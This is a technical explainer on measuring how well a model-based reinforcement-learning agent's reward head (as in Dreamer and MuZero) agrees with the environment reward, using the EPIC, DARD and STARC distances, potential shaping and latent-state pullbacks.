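# Comparing a reward head on learned latent states with the environment reward: EPIC, DARD and STARC

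## What a reward head is and when it agrees with the environment reward

A reward head is a small neural network inside a reinforcement-learning agent that predicts reward from the agent's internal state. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and is trained to collect more of it. Some agents do much of this training on imagined experience, which they generate with a learned model of the environment and score with the reward head. The head's predictions then replace the environment's reward, so it matters how well the two agree. Three distances from the literature on reward learning, EPIC, DARD and STARC, measure how much two reward functions differ, excluding differences that don't affect which behaviour is better.

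### From environment to reward head

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s') and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. R is the environment reward. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running π produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards, Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The expected return J(π) ranks all policies from worst to best, and in practice a reward function matters only through this policy ordering.

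Agents that work from images rarely observe the state itself. An encoder network maps one observation, or a history of observations and actions, to a vector called the latent state, which the agent uses in place of the state. A second network, the latent dynamics, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. By applying it repeatedly, the agent can predict a sequence of latent states, called imagined latents, without new observations. The reward head predicts the reward from a latent state, with or without the action.

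*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a large example, Dreamer 4, which plays Minecraft from raw pixels with mouse and keyboard. A tokenizer of 400 million parameters first learns to compress video frames into vectors, and then a transformer of 1.6 billion parameters learns to predict the next vectors from past ones and from actions. Both learn from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. In the terms used here, the encoder is the tokenizer together with the part of the transformer that reads the past. Dreamer 4 then gets a policy head and a reward head. The reward head learns to predict sparse rewards of 0 or 1 for 20 tasks, derived from event annotations in the recordings.

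After that, Dreamer 4 learns without interacting with the game. The transformer generates a rollout from a recorded starting point, with the policy head choosing the actions and the reward head assigning a reward to every step. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximise those rewards. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long test episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone.

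Other agents predict reward differently. In the original Dreamer, from *Dream to Control* (2019), the reward head takes only the latent state as input. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, in which the dynamics function itself returns a reward for each latent state and action. A tree search uses the predictions to pick moves.

### Why the head needs checking

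In a Dreamer-type agent, the policy learns only from the reward head, which is itself trained on the environment reward. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) reports failures of this head in DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the head missed most of the sparse rewards. In a robot-arm task with several stages, it did not reliably detect completion of the second stage, and the policy got stuck after the first. Lee, Abbeel and Lee then spread each reward over neighbouring time steps before training the head on it. The head predicted most of the smoothed rewards, and the agent did much better on that task and on two other manipulation tasks. Since nothing else had changed, this is fairly direct evidence that the head had been limiting the policy's performance.

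*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between a policy's imagined and real return by a term for errors in the dynamics plus ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error the reward model makes anywhere. The second term is the sum of an error of at most ε at every step, weighted by 1 + γ + γ² + …. At Dreamer 4's discount of 0.997, the multiplier is about 333, so an error of 0.01 at each step could shift the return by more than 3. This worst-case bound held in all 525 configurations tested, but the actual gap was a median of 1.5% of the bound.

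The kind of error also matters. Timor and colleagues show that zero-mean noise in the reward leaves the policy gradient unbiased, so averaging over more rollouts reduces the effect of the noise, but it does not remove a systematic bias. A systematic bias is harmless, however large, if it adds the same amount to every policy's expected return, because its gradient is then zero.

During imagination, the reward head takes imagined latents as input. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives that even a head with uniformly small one-step error can become less accurate along a rollout, because its inputs drift. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) adds a separate loss that trains the reward head along imagined trajectories.

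### Why squared error is a poor test

Prediction error is an obvious but flawed way to check a reward head. It is usually the mean squared difference between predicted and observed reward, which developers already have because it is the typical training loss. A toy environment with two rooms, A and B, shows the flaw. At each step the agent stays or switches rooms, and the chosen move always works. The reward is 1 for every step that ends in B and 0 otherwise, so the rewards for the transitions A→A, A→B, B→A and B→B are (0, 1, 0, 1).

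A head that outputs double the environment reward, (0, 2, 0, 2), has a mean squared error of (0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. It doubles the return of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A head that outputs 0 everywhere has the same error but ties all policies, so mean squared error doesn't show whether a head preserves the ranking.

If the environment reward in room B is 0.01 instead of 1 and the head outputs −0.01, the two differ by 0.02 on half of the transitions, and the mean squared error is 0.0002. A policy trained on this head will still always avoid room B. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) extends the point to any non-constant reward R. The rewards εR and −εR can be arbitrarily close even though they rank policies in opposite orders, and R can be arbitrarily far from a large multiple of itself that ranks policies the same way.

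This matters in practice when rewards are sparse. If a reward of 1 arrives once in 100 steps, a head that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 0.01. A head that predicts the reward one step late is wrong at both the true step and the next one, so its error is 0.02. Lee and colleagues suspect that this difference in error is why reward heads fail to predict sparse rewards. Yet if the episode continues after the event, delaying every reward by one step multiplies every return by γ, so the late head still orders all policies correctly despite its higher error.

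Better reward prediction does not always lead to a better policy. In Crafter, smoothing improved the head's hit rate on 15 of 19 achievements, but agents trained with two of the three smoothing methods did worse than the unmodified agent. Lee and colleagues attribute this to false positives, which the hit rate does not count.

Prediction error is still informative in two cases. If it is zero on every transition that matters, the head is right, and the bound of Timor and colleagues shows that a uniformly tiny error cannot change returns much. Outside these cases, prediction error is not a reliable measure of whether the head agrees with the environment reward.

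One could instead train a policy on the head and measure the environment reward it earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), who introduced EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and cannot distinguish a bad reward from a failure of policy training. The test also passes some rewards that it should fail. If the true order of three states, from best to worst, is A, B, C and the learned order is A, C, B, the agent goes to A and the error stays hidden until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C, the worst state.

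### Three changes that leave the policy ordering alone

A better test has to identify which differences are harmless. The simplest harmless difference is positive scaling, where replacing R by cR, with c > 0, multiplies every expected return by c.

Potential shaping takes any bounded function Φ of the state, the potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. Along a trajectory of T steps the added terms are

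[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term of the next bracket, so the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As T grows, the first term goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the agent's actions don't affect, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount.

In the two-room example, let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Shaping adds (0, 9, −10, −1) to the four rewards, changing them from (0, 1, 0, 1) to (0, 10, −10, 0). A head that outputs these shaped rewards gives 10 for entering B and −10 for leaving it. Its mean squared error is 45.5, about ninety times that of the all-zero head. Starting from A, moving to B and staying there has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under the environment reward and 10 + 0 + 0 + … = 10 under the shaped reward. Switching rooms at every step has a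 return of about 5.26 under both.

A head trained to match observed rewards can acquire a shaping term when its rewards are mistimed. Let the state include a memory m of the previous reward, as a latent state computed from a history can, and let Φ = −m. Scaling the environment reward r by γ and adding the shaping term gives γr + γ(−r) + m = m, which is the output of the late head from above. Lee and colleagues similarly add past states to the current state to prove that smoothing over past rewards preserves optimal policies.

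Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ordering of policies only under certain conditions. If episodes end, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on when and where they end, and it vanishes only if Φ is zero at terminal states. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study of simulated navigation, gives the same condition for its shaping equivalence to hold exactly. Even a constant offset is affected, since adding c to every reward is shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1) in an endless task, but a positive offset rewards the agent for taking longer in a task that ends on success. The potential must also stay fixed over time, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so a comparison makes most sense for one saved version of a head rather than one that is still learning. Even if the ordering is unchanged,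 learning may not be equally easy, since the agent's value estimates have to account for Φ.

S'-redistribution, the last of the three, changes rewards across next states while keeping the expected reward of each state and action the same. Suppose a lever leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the environment gives a reward of 0 in one and 2 in the other. Giving 1 in both is an S'-redistribution. A MuZero-type head takes only the latent state and the action as input, so it can't predict which state will follow, and the prediction with the least squared error is the mean, 1. Its mean squared error on this lever stays at 1 however long it trains, but the difference doesn't change any policy's expected return.

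Redistribution also permits any change to the rewards of impossible transitions, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes. A transition (s, a, s') is impossible if the environment's dynamics cannot produce it. In the two rooms, choosing "stay" in A and landing in B is impossible, so a head may assign it a reward of a million without affecting any policy's return. Scaling and shaping are harmless under any dynamics, but a redistribution that is harmless under one transition function may not be under another.

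Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the list is complete. In a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, all states reachable, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. The "if" part follows from the sums above. The "only if" part uses the fact that a policy's expected return is the sum, over state-action pairs, of the expected reward times the discounted frequency with which the policy visits the pair. For a given reward, the return is therefore a linear function of these frequencies. Two such functions that rank all achievable frequencies the same way can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, and the rewards that add the same constant to every policy's return are exactly the combinations of shaping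 and redistribution.

The theorem concerns the ordering of all policies. Many more changes to a reward preserve the best policy without preserving the whole ordering. The whole ordering is the more useful standard for a reward head, because training moves through many imperfect policies and often stops at one. For example, an agent that finds diamonds in 0.7% of episodes is far from optimal.

### From a yes-or-no question to a distance

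Exact equivalence is too strict a test for a neural network, which will always miss it by a little. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates an earlier theorem that, on any sufficiently rich set of policies, if two rewards are not equivalent and neither ranks all policies equally, they must rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. Practically every reward head therefore reverses some pair, so a useful comparison has to measure how bad the reversals are.

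This requires a pseudometric. A pseudometric is symmetric, never negative, and obeys the triangle inequality (going from one reward to another through a third is never shorter than going directly), but unlike an ordinary distance it can be zero between two different objects, here two equivalent rewards. EPIC, DARD and STARC all get this property by canonicalisation, which means rewriting each reward in a standard form so that equivalent rewards become identical. EPIC (2020) removes shaping and scale without using the dynamics. DARD (2022) uses the transition function. STARC (2023) is a family of distances that also removes S'-redistribution. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates the result that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards order policies the same way.

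The last step in both EPIC and DARD is to compute the Pearson distance between the two rewards. This distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the rewards over many transitions sampled from a chosen distribution, called the coverage distribution. It is 0 when one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, about 0.71 when the two are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exactly opposed. A distance of 0.7 is easy to misread as 30% agreement, when in fact the rewards have almost no linear relation.

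The table applies it to the raw rewards of the two-room example, with equal weight on the four possible transitions.

| Environment reward | Reward head | Mean squared error | Policy ordering | Pearson distance, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 2) | 0.5 | same | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 10, −10, 0) | 45.5 | same | 0.38 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | all policies tie | undefined |
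| (0, 0.01, 0, 0.01) | (0, −0.01, 0, −0.01) | 0.0002 | opposite | 1 |

Correlation accounts for scale and sign but not for shaping, so the second head has a correlation of 0.38 with the environment reward even though the two are equivalent. To remove the effect of shaping, the rewards have to be canonicalised before the correlation is computed. A constant head has no variance, so its correlation is undefined, and an automated measurement should handle that case separately.

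Regret, the return lost under one reward by following a policy chosen for another, is the consequence that ultimately matters. In the last row, with γ = 0.9 and a start in room A, the best policy under the environment reward earns 0.1 and the best policy under the head earns 0, so the regret is the full 0.1. Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC gives an upper bound on the regret of optimal policies, given adequate coverage. Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret for STARC, and they note that DARD was introduced without a regret bound.

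### The published record

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report EPIC, DARD or STARC for the reward head of a Dreamer-type or MuZero-type agent, so the procedure for applying them to such a head has to be derived from their definitions.

The closest published use is a benchmark in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It covers 2,454 trajectories from five text-based environments and scores reward predictors built on language models by a simplified EPIC distance, computed within each trajectory and then averaged. A model trained on all five environments had a distance of 0.28. One trained only on a shopping website had a distance of 0.24 there and 0.71 on household tasks, which is the value for no correlation. A head that matches the environment reward well on its training distribution can therefore be uncorrelated with it elsewhere,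 at least in text. Other papers apply EPIC to rewards computed from images, including *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025).

Two results suggest that the distance does not reliably predict performance. In a small grid world, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that the EPIC distance between learned and true reward began to rise after 400,000 training steps, but new agents trained on the learned reward did not seem to perform worse. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared rewards from four automated design methods with the reference rewards of robotics benchmarks. Across tasks, the rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was close to zero (−0.08 on one suite and +0.08 on the other). Those methods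 search for any reward that trains a successful policy, and many rewards far from the reference can do that. A reward head is meant to reproduce one particular reward, so a large distance is more direct evidence against it, but it still does not show how much return the agent will lose.

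## Putting the head and the environment reward on the same domain

EPIC, DARD and STARC measure the distance between two functions of a transition (s, a, s'). The environment reward is such a function, but a reward head takes latent states, so none of the distances applies to it directly. The first step is to rewrite the head as a function of real transitions.

### The pulled-back reward

Write φ for the encoder and R̂ for the reward head. The pulled-back reward is the head applied to encoded states:

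R̂_φ(s, a, s') = R̂(φ(s), a, φ(s'))

The pulled-back reward for a transition is the head's output given the action and the encoded observations of s and s'. Suppose that in the two-room environment the latent is a single number, with φ(A) = 0.2 and φ(B) = 0.7, and that the head computes 2z' − 0.4, where z' is the latent of the next state. On A→A, A→B, B→A and B→B, the pulled-back reward is then (0, 1, 0, 1), the same as the environment reward.

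An encoder that outputs 2 and 7 instead, with a head that computes 0.2z' − 0.4, has the same pulled-back reward. The pulled-back reward therefore does not depend on the choice of latent coordinates, which is essential because training does not fix them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* does not require MuZero's latents to match the environment's true state, or even to keep enough information to reconstruct the observation.

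The pulled-back reward exists whenever the latent is a function of the state. Writing the environment reward as a function of latents instead is possible only if states that share a latent have the same reward.

### What real heads take as input

MuZero's head takes a latent and an action, so its pulled-back reward is R̂(φ(s), a), which does not depend on the next state. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a continuous-control agent that plans in latent space. Its head is of the same type, R(z, a, e), where e is a learned vector that identifies the task. One TD-MPC2 model performs 80 tasks. Holding e fixed gives one pulled-back reward per task, and each needs its own comparison.

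Dreamer-type reward heads take as input the latent that the agent has reached. In DreamerV2 (*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, 2020), the latent consists of a memory, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), and a vector z_t that the encoder samples given h_t and the current image. The head predicts r_t from h_t and z_t. It has no separate action input, but h_t depends on the previous latent and action, so the head can still learn a reward that depends on them. DreamerV3 keeps this arrangement.

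Dreamer 4 replaces the memory with a transformer that attends to past frames. Its reward head uses the transformer's output at step t to predict the reward at that step and at each of the next eight. A comparison should use the head's prediction for step t. The policy head predicts the action at step t from the same transformer output, so that output presumably does not contain the action.

| Agent | Inputs of the reward head | Pulled-back reward |
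|---|---|---|
| MuZero | latent, action | R̂(φ(s), a) |
| TD-MPC2 | latent, action, task vector | R̂(φ(s), a, e), e fixed |
| DreamerV2, DreamerV3 | latent reached, including memory | R̂(φ(s')), with s and a entering through the memory |
| Dreamer 4 | transformer output at the current step, for one task | R̂(φ(s')), with the past entering through attention |

The first two heads' outputs cannot depend on the next state, so even a perfect head matches the environment reward only up to S'-redistribution. STARC ignores this difference, but EPIC does not.

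For the Dreamer heads, the reward for moving from s to s' should be paired with the latent of s', but some datasets store it with s. If the comparison is off by one step, a correct head looks like the late head of the previous section. Shifting the head's outputs by one step in each direction and checking which alignment correlates best with the recorded rewards usually reveals the error.

The head's training target also needs checking. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the "reward predictor" takes a latent and an action and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Its target is the discounted sum of the next N rewards, not the one-step reward, so comparing it with the environment reward would mostly measure this difference in definition.

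### Shaping in latent space and in state space

Suppose two heads differ by γΨ(z') − Ψ(z), where Ψ is a bounded function of the latent. Substituting encoded states gives

γΨ(φ(s')) − Ψ(φ(s)),

which is potential shaping in the environment, with potential Φ(s) = Ψ(φ(s)). Heads that differ by shaping in latent space therefore have equivalent pulled-back rewards, and the distances ignore the difference as they should. Liang and colleagues use shaping of this form as an exploration bonus, with a potential that measures how far a latent lies from an average latent. That average comes from the current training batch, so the potential moves during training, and the equivalence holds exactly only for a frozen copy.

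A potential on states comes from a potential on latents only if it has the same value at any two states that share a latent. If the encoder maps states with different potentials to the same latent, the head cannot reproduce the shaping term, and its approximation of that term can change the policy ordering.

An example environment has three rooms, A, B1 and B2. From A the agent can enter B1 or B2, and from either it can only return to A. The environment gives a reward of 1 for entering B2, and its designer adds shaping with Φ(B1) = 10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 9 for entering B1, 1 for entering B2, −10 for leaving B1 and 0 for leaving B2. A round trip from A has a discounted return of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 through B1 and 1 through B2, so B2 is still the better room.

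Now suppose an encoder without memory gives B1 and B2 the same latent, and a MuZero-type head is trained on equal numbers of visits to each. The head can predict the rewards for entering, 9 and 1, correctly because the action identifies the room. For leaving, it can only predict the average, −5. A round trip through B1 then appears to be worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and one through B2 appears to be worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. A policy trained on this head goes to the wrong room, even though the shaping term does not change the optimal policy in the environment.

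Training the encoder and the head together discourages this kind of merging, because separating B1 from B2 would reduce the reward loss. Dreamer 4's tokenizer gets no signal from the reward loss, because its training ends before the reward head exists.

### Latents that depend on history

So far φ has been a function of the current state, but in practice MuZero's encoder takes all past observations, the Dreamer memory accumulates them, and Dreamer 4 attends to up to 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play. An agent that reaches the same state by two routes can have a different latent each time, in which case φ(s) has no single value.

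One fix is to enlarge the state. Timor and colleagues point out that a state can account for any dependence on the past if it includes a summary of the past, for example from a recurrent network. Let the enlarged state be (s, m), where m is the agent's memory (h and z in DreamerV2, or the contents of the context window in Dreamer 4). The environment produces s' from s and a, and the encoder produces m' from m, a and the new observation, so the current pair and the action determine the probabilities of the next pair. The environment reward doesn't depend on m, and the head uses only m, a and m', but both are functions of the same transitions.

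This repair makes the comparison more lenient because the potential may now depend on memory as well as on the state, which is why the late head of the previous section counts as equivalent to the environment reward. That is appropriate for these agents, whose policies also act on the latent. But the enlarged state space is usually far too big to enumerate, so the comparison has to use sampled transitions. Skalse and Abate's completeness theorem also no longer strictly applies, since it assumes finitely many states. Most pairs of enlarged states cannot follow one another, which affects EPIC because it evaluates rewards on these impossible transitions.

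The alternative is to average over histories. For each transition (s, a, s'), we take the mean of the head's outputs over every occurrence of that transition in the data. The result is again a function of (s, a, s'), but it depends on the policy that collected the data.

For example, suppose a head in the two rooms correctly outputs 1 for moving from A to B if the agent was also in A on the previous step, and 0 if it had just arrived from B. If the data policy switches rooms with probability p at every step, it spends half its time in each room in the long run, so an agent in A was also there on the previous step with probability 1 − p. The averaged reward for A→B is therefore 1 − p. The same head gives an average of 0.9 if the policy rarely switches (p = 0.1) and 0.1 if it usually does (p = 0.9).

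Averaging can also hide errors. If the true reward is 1 and the head outputs 0 after one history and 2 after another that is equally common, the averaged output matches the true reward exactly. But training on the head will favour policies that produce the second history, if the policy can influence which one occurs. The enlarged state is therefore better for judging what the agent optimises. Averaged results are easier to report because they refer only to the environment's own states, but the report should also state which data policy was used for the averaging.

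A smaller complication is that the Dreamer encoders sample z_t at random, so the head's output varies even for a fixed history, and this noise lowers the correlation. Averaging over several draws removes the noise, but it also removes any link between the noise and the action. Such a link can exist because the policy acts on the same sampled latent. Keeping z_t in the enlarged state preserves the link.

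### The floor set by merged states

If an encoder merges states that differ in reward, even the best possible head has a nonzero distance from the environment reward. This minimum distance follows from how much of the reward's variance the latents explain.

Let X be the environment reward on a transition drawn from the coverage distribution, and let L be the head's inputs for that transition. The variance of X splits into two parts:

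Var(X) = Var(E[X | L]) + E[Var(X | L)]

The first part is the variance that the inputs explain. The second is the variance among transitions with identical inputs. Let q be the explained share, Var(E[X | L]) / Var(X). Whatever the head computes, its output is some function g(L), so

Cov(X, g) = Cov(E[X | L], g) ≤ √Var(E[X | L]) · √Var(g),

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Dividing by the standard deviations of X and g gives ρ ≤ √q. A head reaches this limit if it outputs E[X | L], or any positive multiple of it plus a constant. The Pearson distance is therefore at least √((1 − √q)/2).

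| Share of reward variance explained | Best correlation | Lowest Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.995 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.949 | 0.16 |
| 73% (three-room example) | 0.852 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.707 | 0.38 |

The floor rises steeply at first. It is about √u/2 for a small unexplained share u, so losing just 1% of the variance raises it to 0.05. In the three-room example, the environment rewards are (9, 1, −10, 0) and the best head's outputs are (9, 1, −5, −5), with variances of 45.5 and 33. Their correlation is high, at 0.85, but the head still sends the agent to the wrong room.

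This calculation uses raw rewards. For EPIC, the same inequality holds if X is the canonicalised environment reward and q is the explained share of that reward. This works because EPIC's canonicalisation averages over states and actions drawn independently of the transition, so the head's canonicalised reward is still a function of latents and the action. DARD and STARC use the transition function at the real state, so two merged states can have different canonicalised values and the argument fails.

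For MuZero-type heads, L contains only φ(s) and a, so the unexplained part includes reward differences between possible next states. These differences are harmless, and setting X to the expected reward given the state and action leaves them out, which isolates the effect of merging.

In practice q is unknown, but one can estimate it by training a separate, flexible regression model to predict X from L and measuring how much variance it explains on held-out transitions. An imperfect regression explains too little variance, so the estimated floor tends to be too high. The estimate still helps show whether the distance comes mainly from the encoder or the head. If a head has a distance of 0.17 and the floor is 0.16, training the head longer would barely help, and the encoder needs improvement. If the distance is 0.40 with the same floor, the head accounts for most of it.

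### Encoded and imagined latents

The pulled-back reward tests the head on latents that come from real observations. A head can be accurate on these and still be wrong on the imagined latents that the agent plans or trains with.

In DreamerV3, as *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes, the encoder gives a distribution over z_t after the agent receives the observation at time t, while the dynamics predictor gives one from the memory alone. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) writes z_t^0 for the encoding of the state at time t and z_t^k for the latent after k further steps of the model. A perfect model in the usual sense would make z_t^1 equal to z_{t+1}^0, but MuZero has no objective that requires this. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) notes that MuZero's dynamics model is trained only to predict future rewards, values and policies. Its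 imagined latents can therefore lie far from the encoded ones even if every prediction is right. TD-MPC2 includes a loss that pulls each predicted latent towards the encoding of the real next state.

The heads also differ in the latents they were trained on. MuZero's was trained on latents up to five steps into a rollout, but a tree search of 800 simulations can go deeper. *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a variant of DreamerV3 with more structured dynamics, trains its reward head only on encoded latents and then uses it to score imagined ones. It adds several losses to reduce this mismatch. Dreamer 4's head trains on latents with added noise, so testing it on clean ones would not match how it is used.

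A direct check is to run the same actions in the model and in the environment, then compare the rewards. Li and colleagues encode 32 steps of a recorded trajectory, then roll the model forward for 64 steps along the recorded actions without further observations. They compare the head's reward with the recorded reward at each step, on 512 sequences from each of nine control tasks. Averaged over all steps and tasks, the mean squared error was 0.93 for DreamerV3 and 0.73 for Koopman Dreamer. At step 64, Koopman Dreamer had the lower error on eight of the nine tasks, but its average error was higher (1.26, against 1.19 for DreamerV3) because its error on the ninth task outweighed its advantage on the others. Computing correlations separately for each task and depth avoids this problem.

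Recording the head's output on the encoded latent of the real state at every step separates two sources of disagreement. The gap between this output and the environment reward is the error already visible in the pulled-back reward, while the gap between it and the head's output on the imagined latent comes from the dynamics. The distances also extend to the paired test if the real state and the imagined latent are treated as one enlarged state, (s, ẑ). The shared action moves both parts, and the environment reward and the imagined reward are two functions of the resulting transition.

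In a random environment, even a perfect model's rewards can be uncorrelated with the recorded ones. For example, the lever gives a reward of 0 or 2, and a perfect model also samples 0 or 2, but independently of the recording. Comparing mean rewards over many restarts of the environment and the model, from the same point and with the same actions, solves this but requires a simulator that can be reset.

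A resettable simulator also allows a stricter version of the comparison, in which the agent's policy chooses actions in imagination and the environment then replays them. Recorded actions may never reach the states where a head overestimates the reward, but a policy trained on the head tends to find them. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) train a small network to steer a robot policy inside a world model, using a learned success classifier as the reward on imagined latents. They add a penalty for straying from the original policy's actions because the network can otherwise exploit the world model's prediction errors.

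Another option is to decode the imagined latent into an observation and compute the environment's reward from that. The Dreamer models before Dreamer 4 include a decoder, as does Dreamer 4's tokenizer. MuZero does not, so *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) added observation reconstruction to MuZero's training to inspect the latents in two board games and three Atari games. The dynamics network became less accurate over longer simulations, and its latents were better in the board games than in Atari. But adding a reconstruction loss changes the encoder, so these results describe a modified agent. Fitting a decoder to the original agent's frozen latents avoids this, although it can recover only what those latents contain.

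Decoding introduces its own errors. Hafner and colleagues report that inventory items in Dreamer 4's generated video are sometimes unclear or change over time. A reward for obtaining an item depends on that detail, so a wrong reward could come from the dynamics or the decoder. One control is to encode real observations, decode the resulting latents, and compute rewards from the output. Any disagreement with the true rewards in this control cannot come from the dynamics. Some rewards also depend on information that no single observation contains, and decoding does not work for those.

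**Bounding the reward error.** If neither test is possible, a bound can still relate the error in the latent to the error in the reward. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* assumes that the true reward changes by at most L_R per unit of distance between states, and that the learned reward is within ε_R of the true one at every state. For a real state G and a predicted state Ĝ, the triangle inequality then gives

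|R_θ(Ĝ, a) − R(G, a)| ≤ ε_R + L_R · d(Ĝ, G).

In that setting predicted and real states are both graphs, so the true reward has a value at Ĝ. It has none at an imagined latent ẑ. The argument still works if one goes through the head's output on the encoded latent instead:

|R̂(ẑ, a) − R(s, a)| ≤ |R̂(ẑ, a) − R̂(φ(s), a)| + |R̂(φ(s), a) − R(s, a)| ≤ L · ‖ẑ − φ(s)‖ + ε

Here L measures how steeply the head changes with its input, and ε is the largest error of the pulled-back reward. With L = 2, a latent error of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the reward error is at most 0.21. Sparse rewards make the bound weak. A head that goes from 0 to 1 over a latent distance of 0.05 has an L of at least 20, so a latent error of 0.05 can change the reward from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

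Li and colleagues also bound the growth of the latent error. If each step multiplies the existing error by at most κ and adds at most δ, a rollout that starts without error has an error of at most δ(1 + κ + … + κ^{H−1}) after H steps. For δ = 0.01 and H = 64, the bound is about 0.1 at κ = 0.9, 0.64 at κ = 1 and 4.3 at κ = 1.05.

The predicted reward can still be inaccurate when the latent error is small, because ε can be large. When Li and colleagues varied how strongly the dynamics contract, the most contractive model had the lowest latent error at step 64 (0.014), but a model with nearly four times that error (0.052) predicted the reward best. Strong contraction can bring latents closer together by discarding information needed to predict the reward. Latent errors are also a poor basis for choosing between separately trained agents, because each model's latents are in different coordinates.

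### Undoing output transforms

Many heads do not output the reward in its original units. A common transform is symlog, which compresses large values:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), with the inverse symexp(x) = sign(x) · (exp(|x|) − 1)

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists symlog among the changes that made DreamerV3's training more stable. Symlog is not linear, so it changes the Pearson distance. Suppose four equally likely transitions have rewards 0, 1, 10 and 100. A perfect head whose outputs are still in symlog form gives 0, 0.69, 2.40 and 4.62. Its correlation with the environment reward is 0.91, and its distance is 0.21 instead of 0. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, as in Dreamer 4's Minecraft tasks, symlog just rescales them, and leaving the outputs in symlog form doesn't change the distance.

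Inverting the transform is not always enough, because inverting a mean does not give the mean of the inverted values. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 trains its reward predictor with a squared loss on symlog values. For the lever that gives a reward of 0 or 2, the best prediction under that loss is the mean of 0 and ln 3, about 0.55. Symexp turns this into 0.73, but the true mean is 1. An agent that relies on this head would prefer a guaranteed reward of 0.9 to the lever. This error is in the head itself, so the comparison should not correct for it.

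Dreamer 4 and Koopman Dreamer use a two-hot output instead. The head assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward values, spaced by symexp, and a training target that falls between two of these values becomes a weight on each. Averaging the values, weighted by their predicted probabilities, gives the correct mean of 1 for the lever. Averaging their symlogs and then inverting the result would give 0.73 again. TD-MPC2 also predicts rewards as classes in a log-transformed space, so the order of averaging and inverting matters there too. The comparison should use the reward value that the agent's code sums into returns.

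Clipping cannot be inverted. If training clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, rewards of 1 and 10 both become 1, and the head cannot recover the difference. Comparing the head with the clipped reward shows whether it learned its target. Comparing it with the original reward also includes the effect of clipping, and this comparison is the relevant one if the agent should maximise the original reward.

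### Frozen and moving encoders

The pulled-back reward depends on both the encoder and the head. In the two rooms, suppose the head outputs its input, R̂(z') = z', with φ(A) = 0 and φ(B) = 1. If an update to the encoder swaps the two latents, the pulled-back reward changes from (0, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 1, 0), and its Pearson distance from the environment reward rises from 0 to 1, although the head's weights stay the same. MuZero and TD-MPC2 train the encoder and the head together, so the latents can change gradually in this way during training. A checkpoint for measurement therefore has to contain the encoder, the memory update, the head and the output transform.

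Combining an old encoder with a new head to find the cause of a change usually gives a meaningless result. Training can rotate the latent space and adjust the head to match, which leaves the pulled-back reward unchanged but makes each part incompatible with the other's earlier version. A cleaner experiment is to freeze the encoder and train only the head, so that any change in the pulled-back reward comes from the head.

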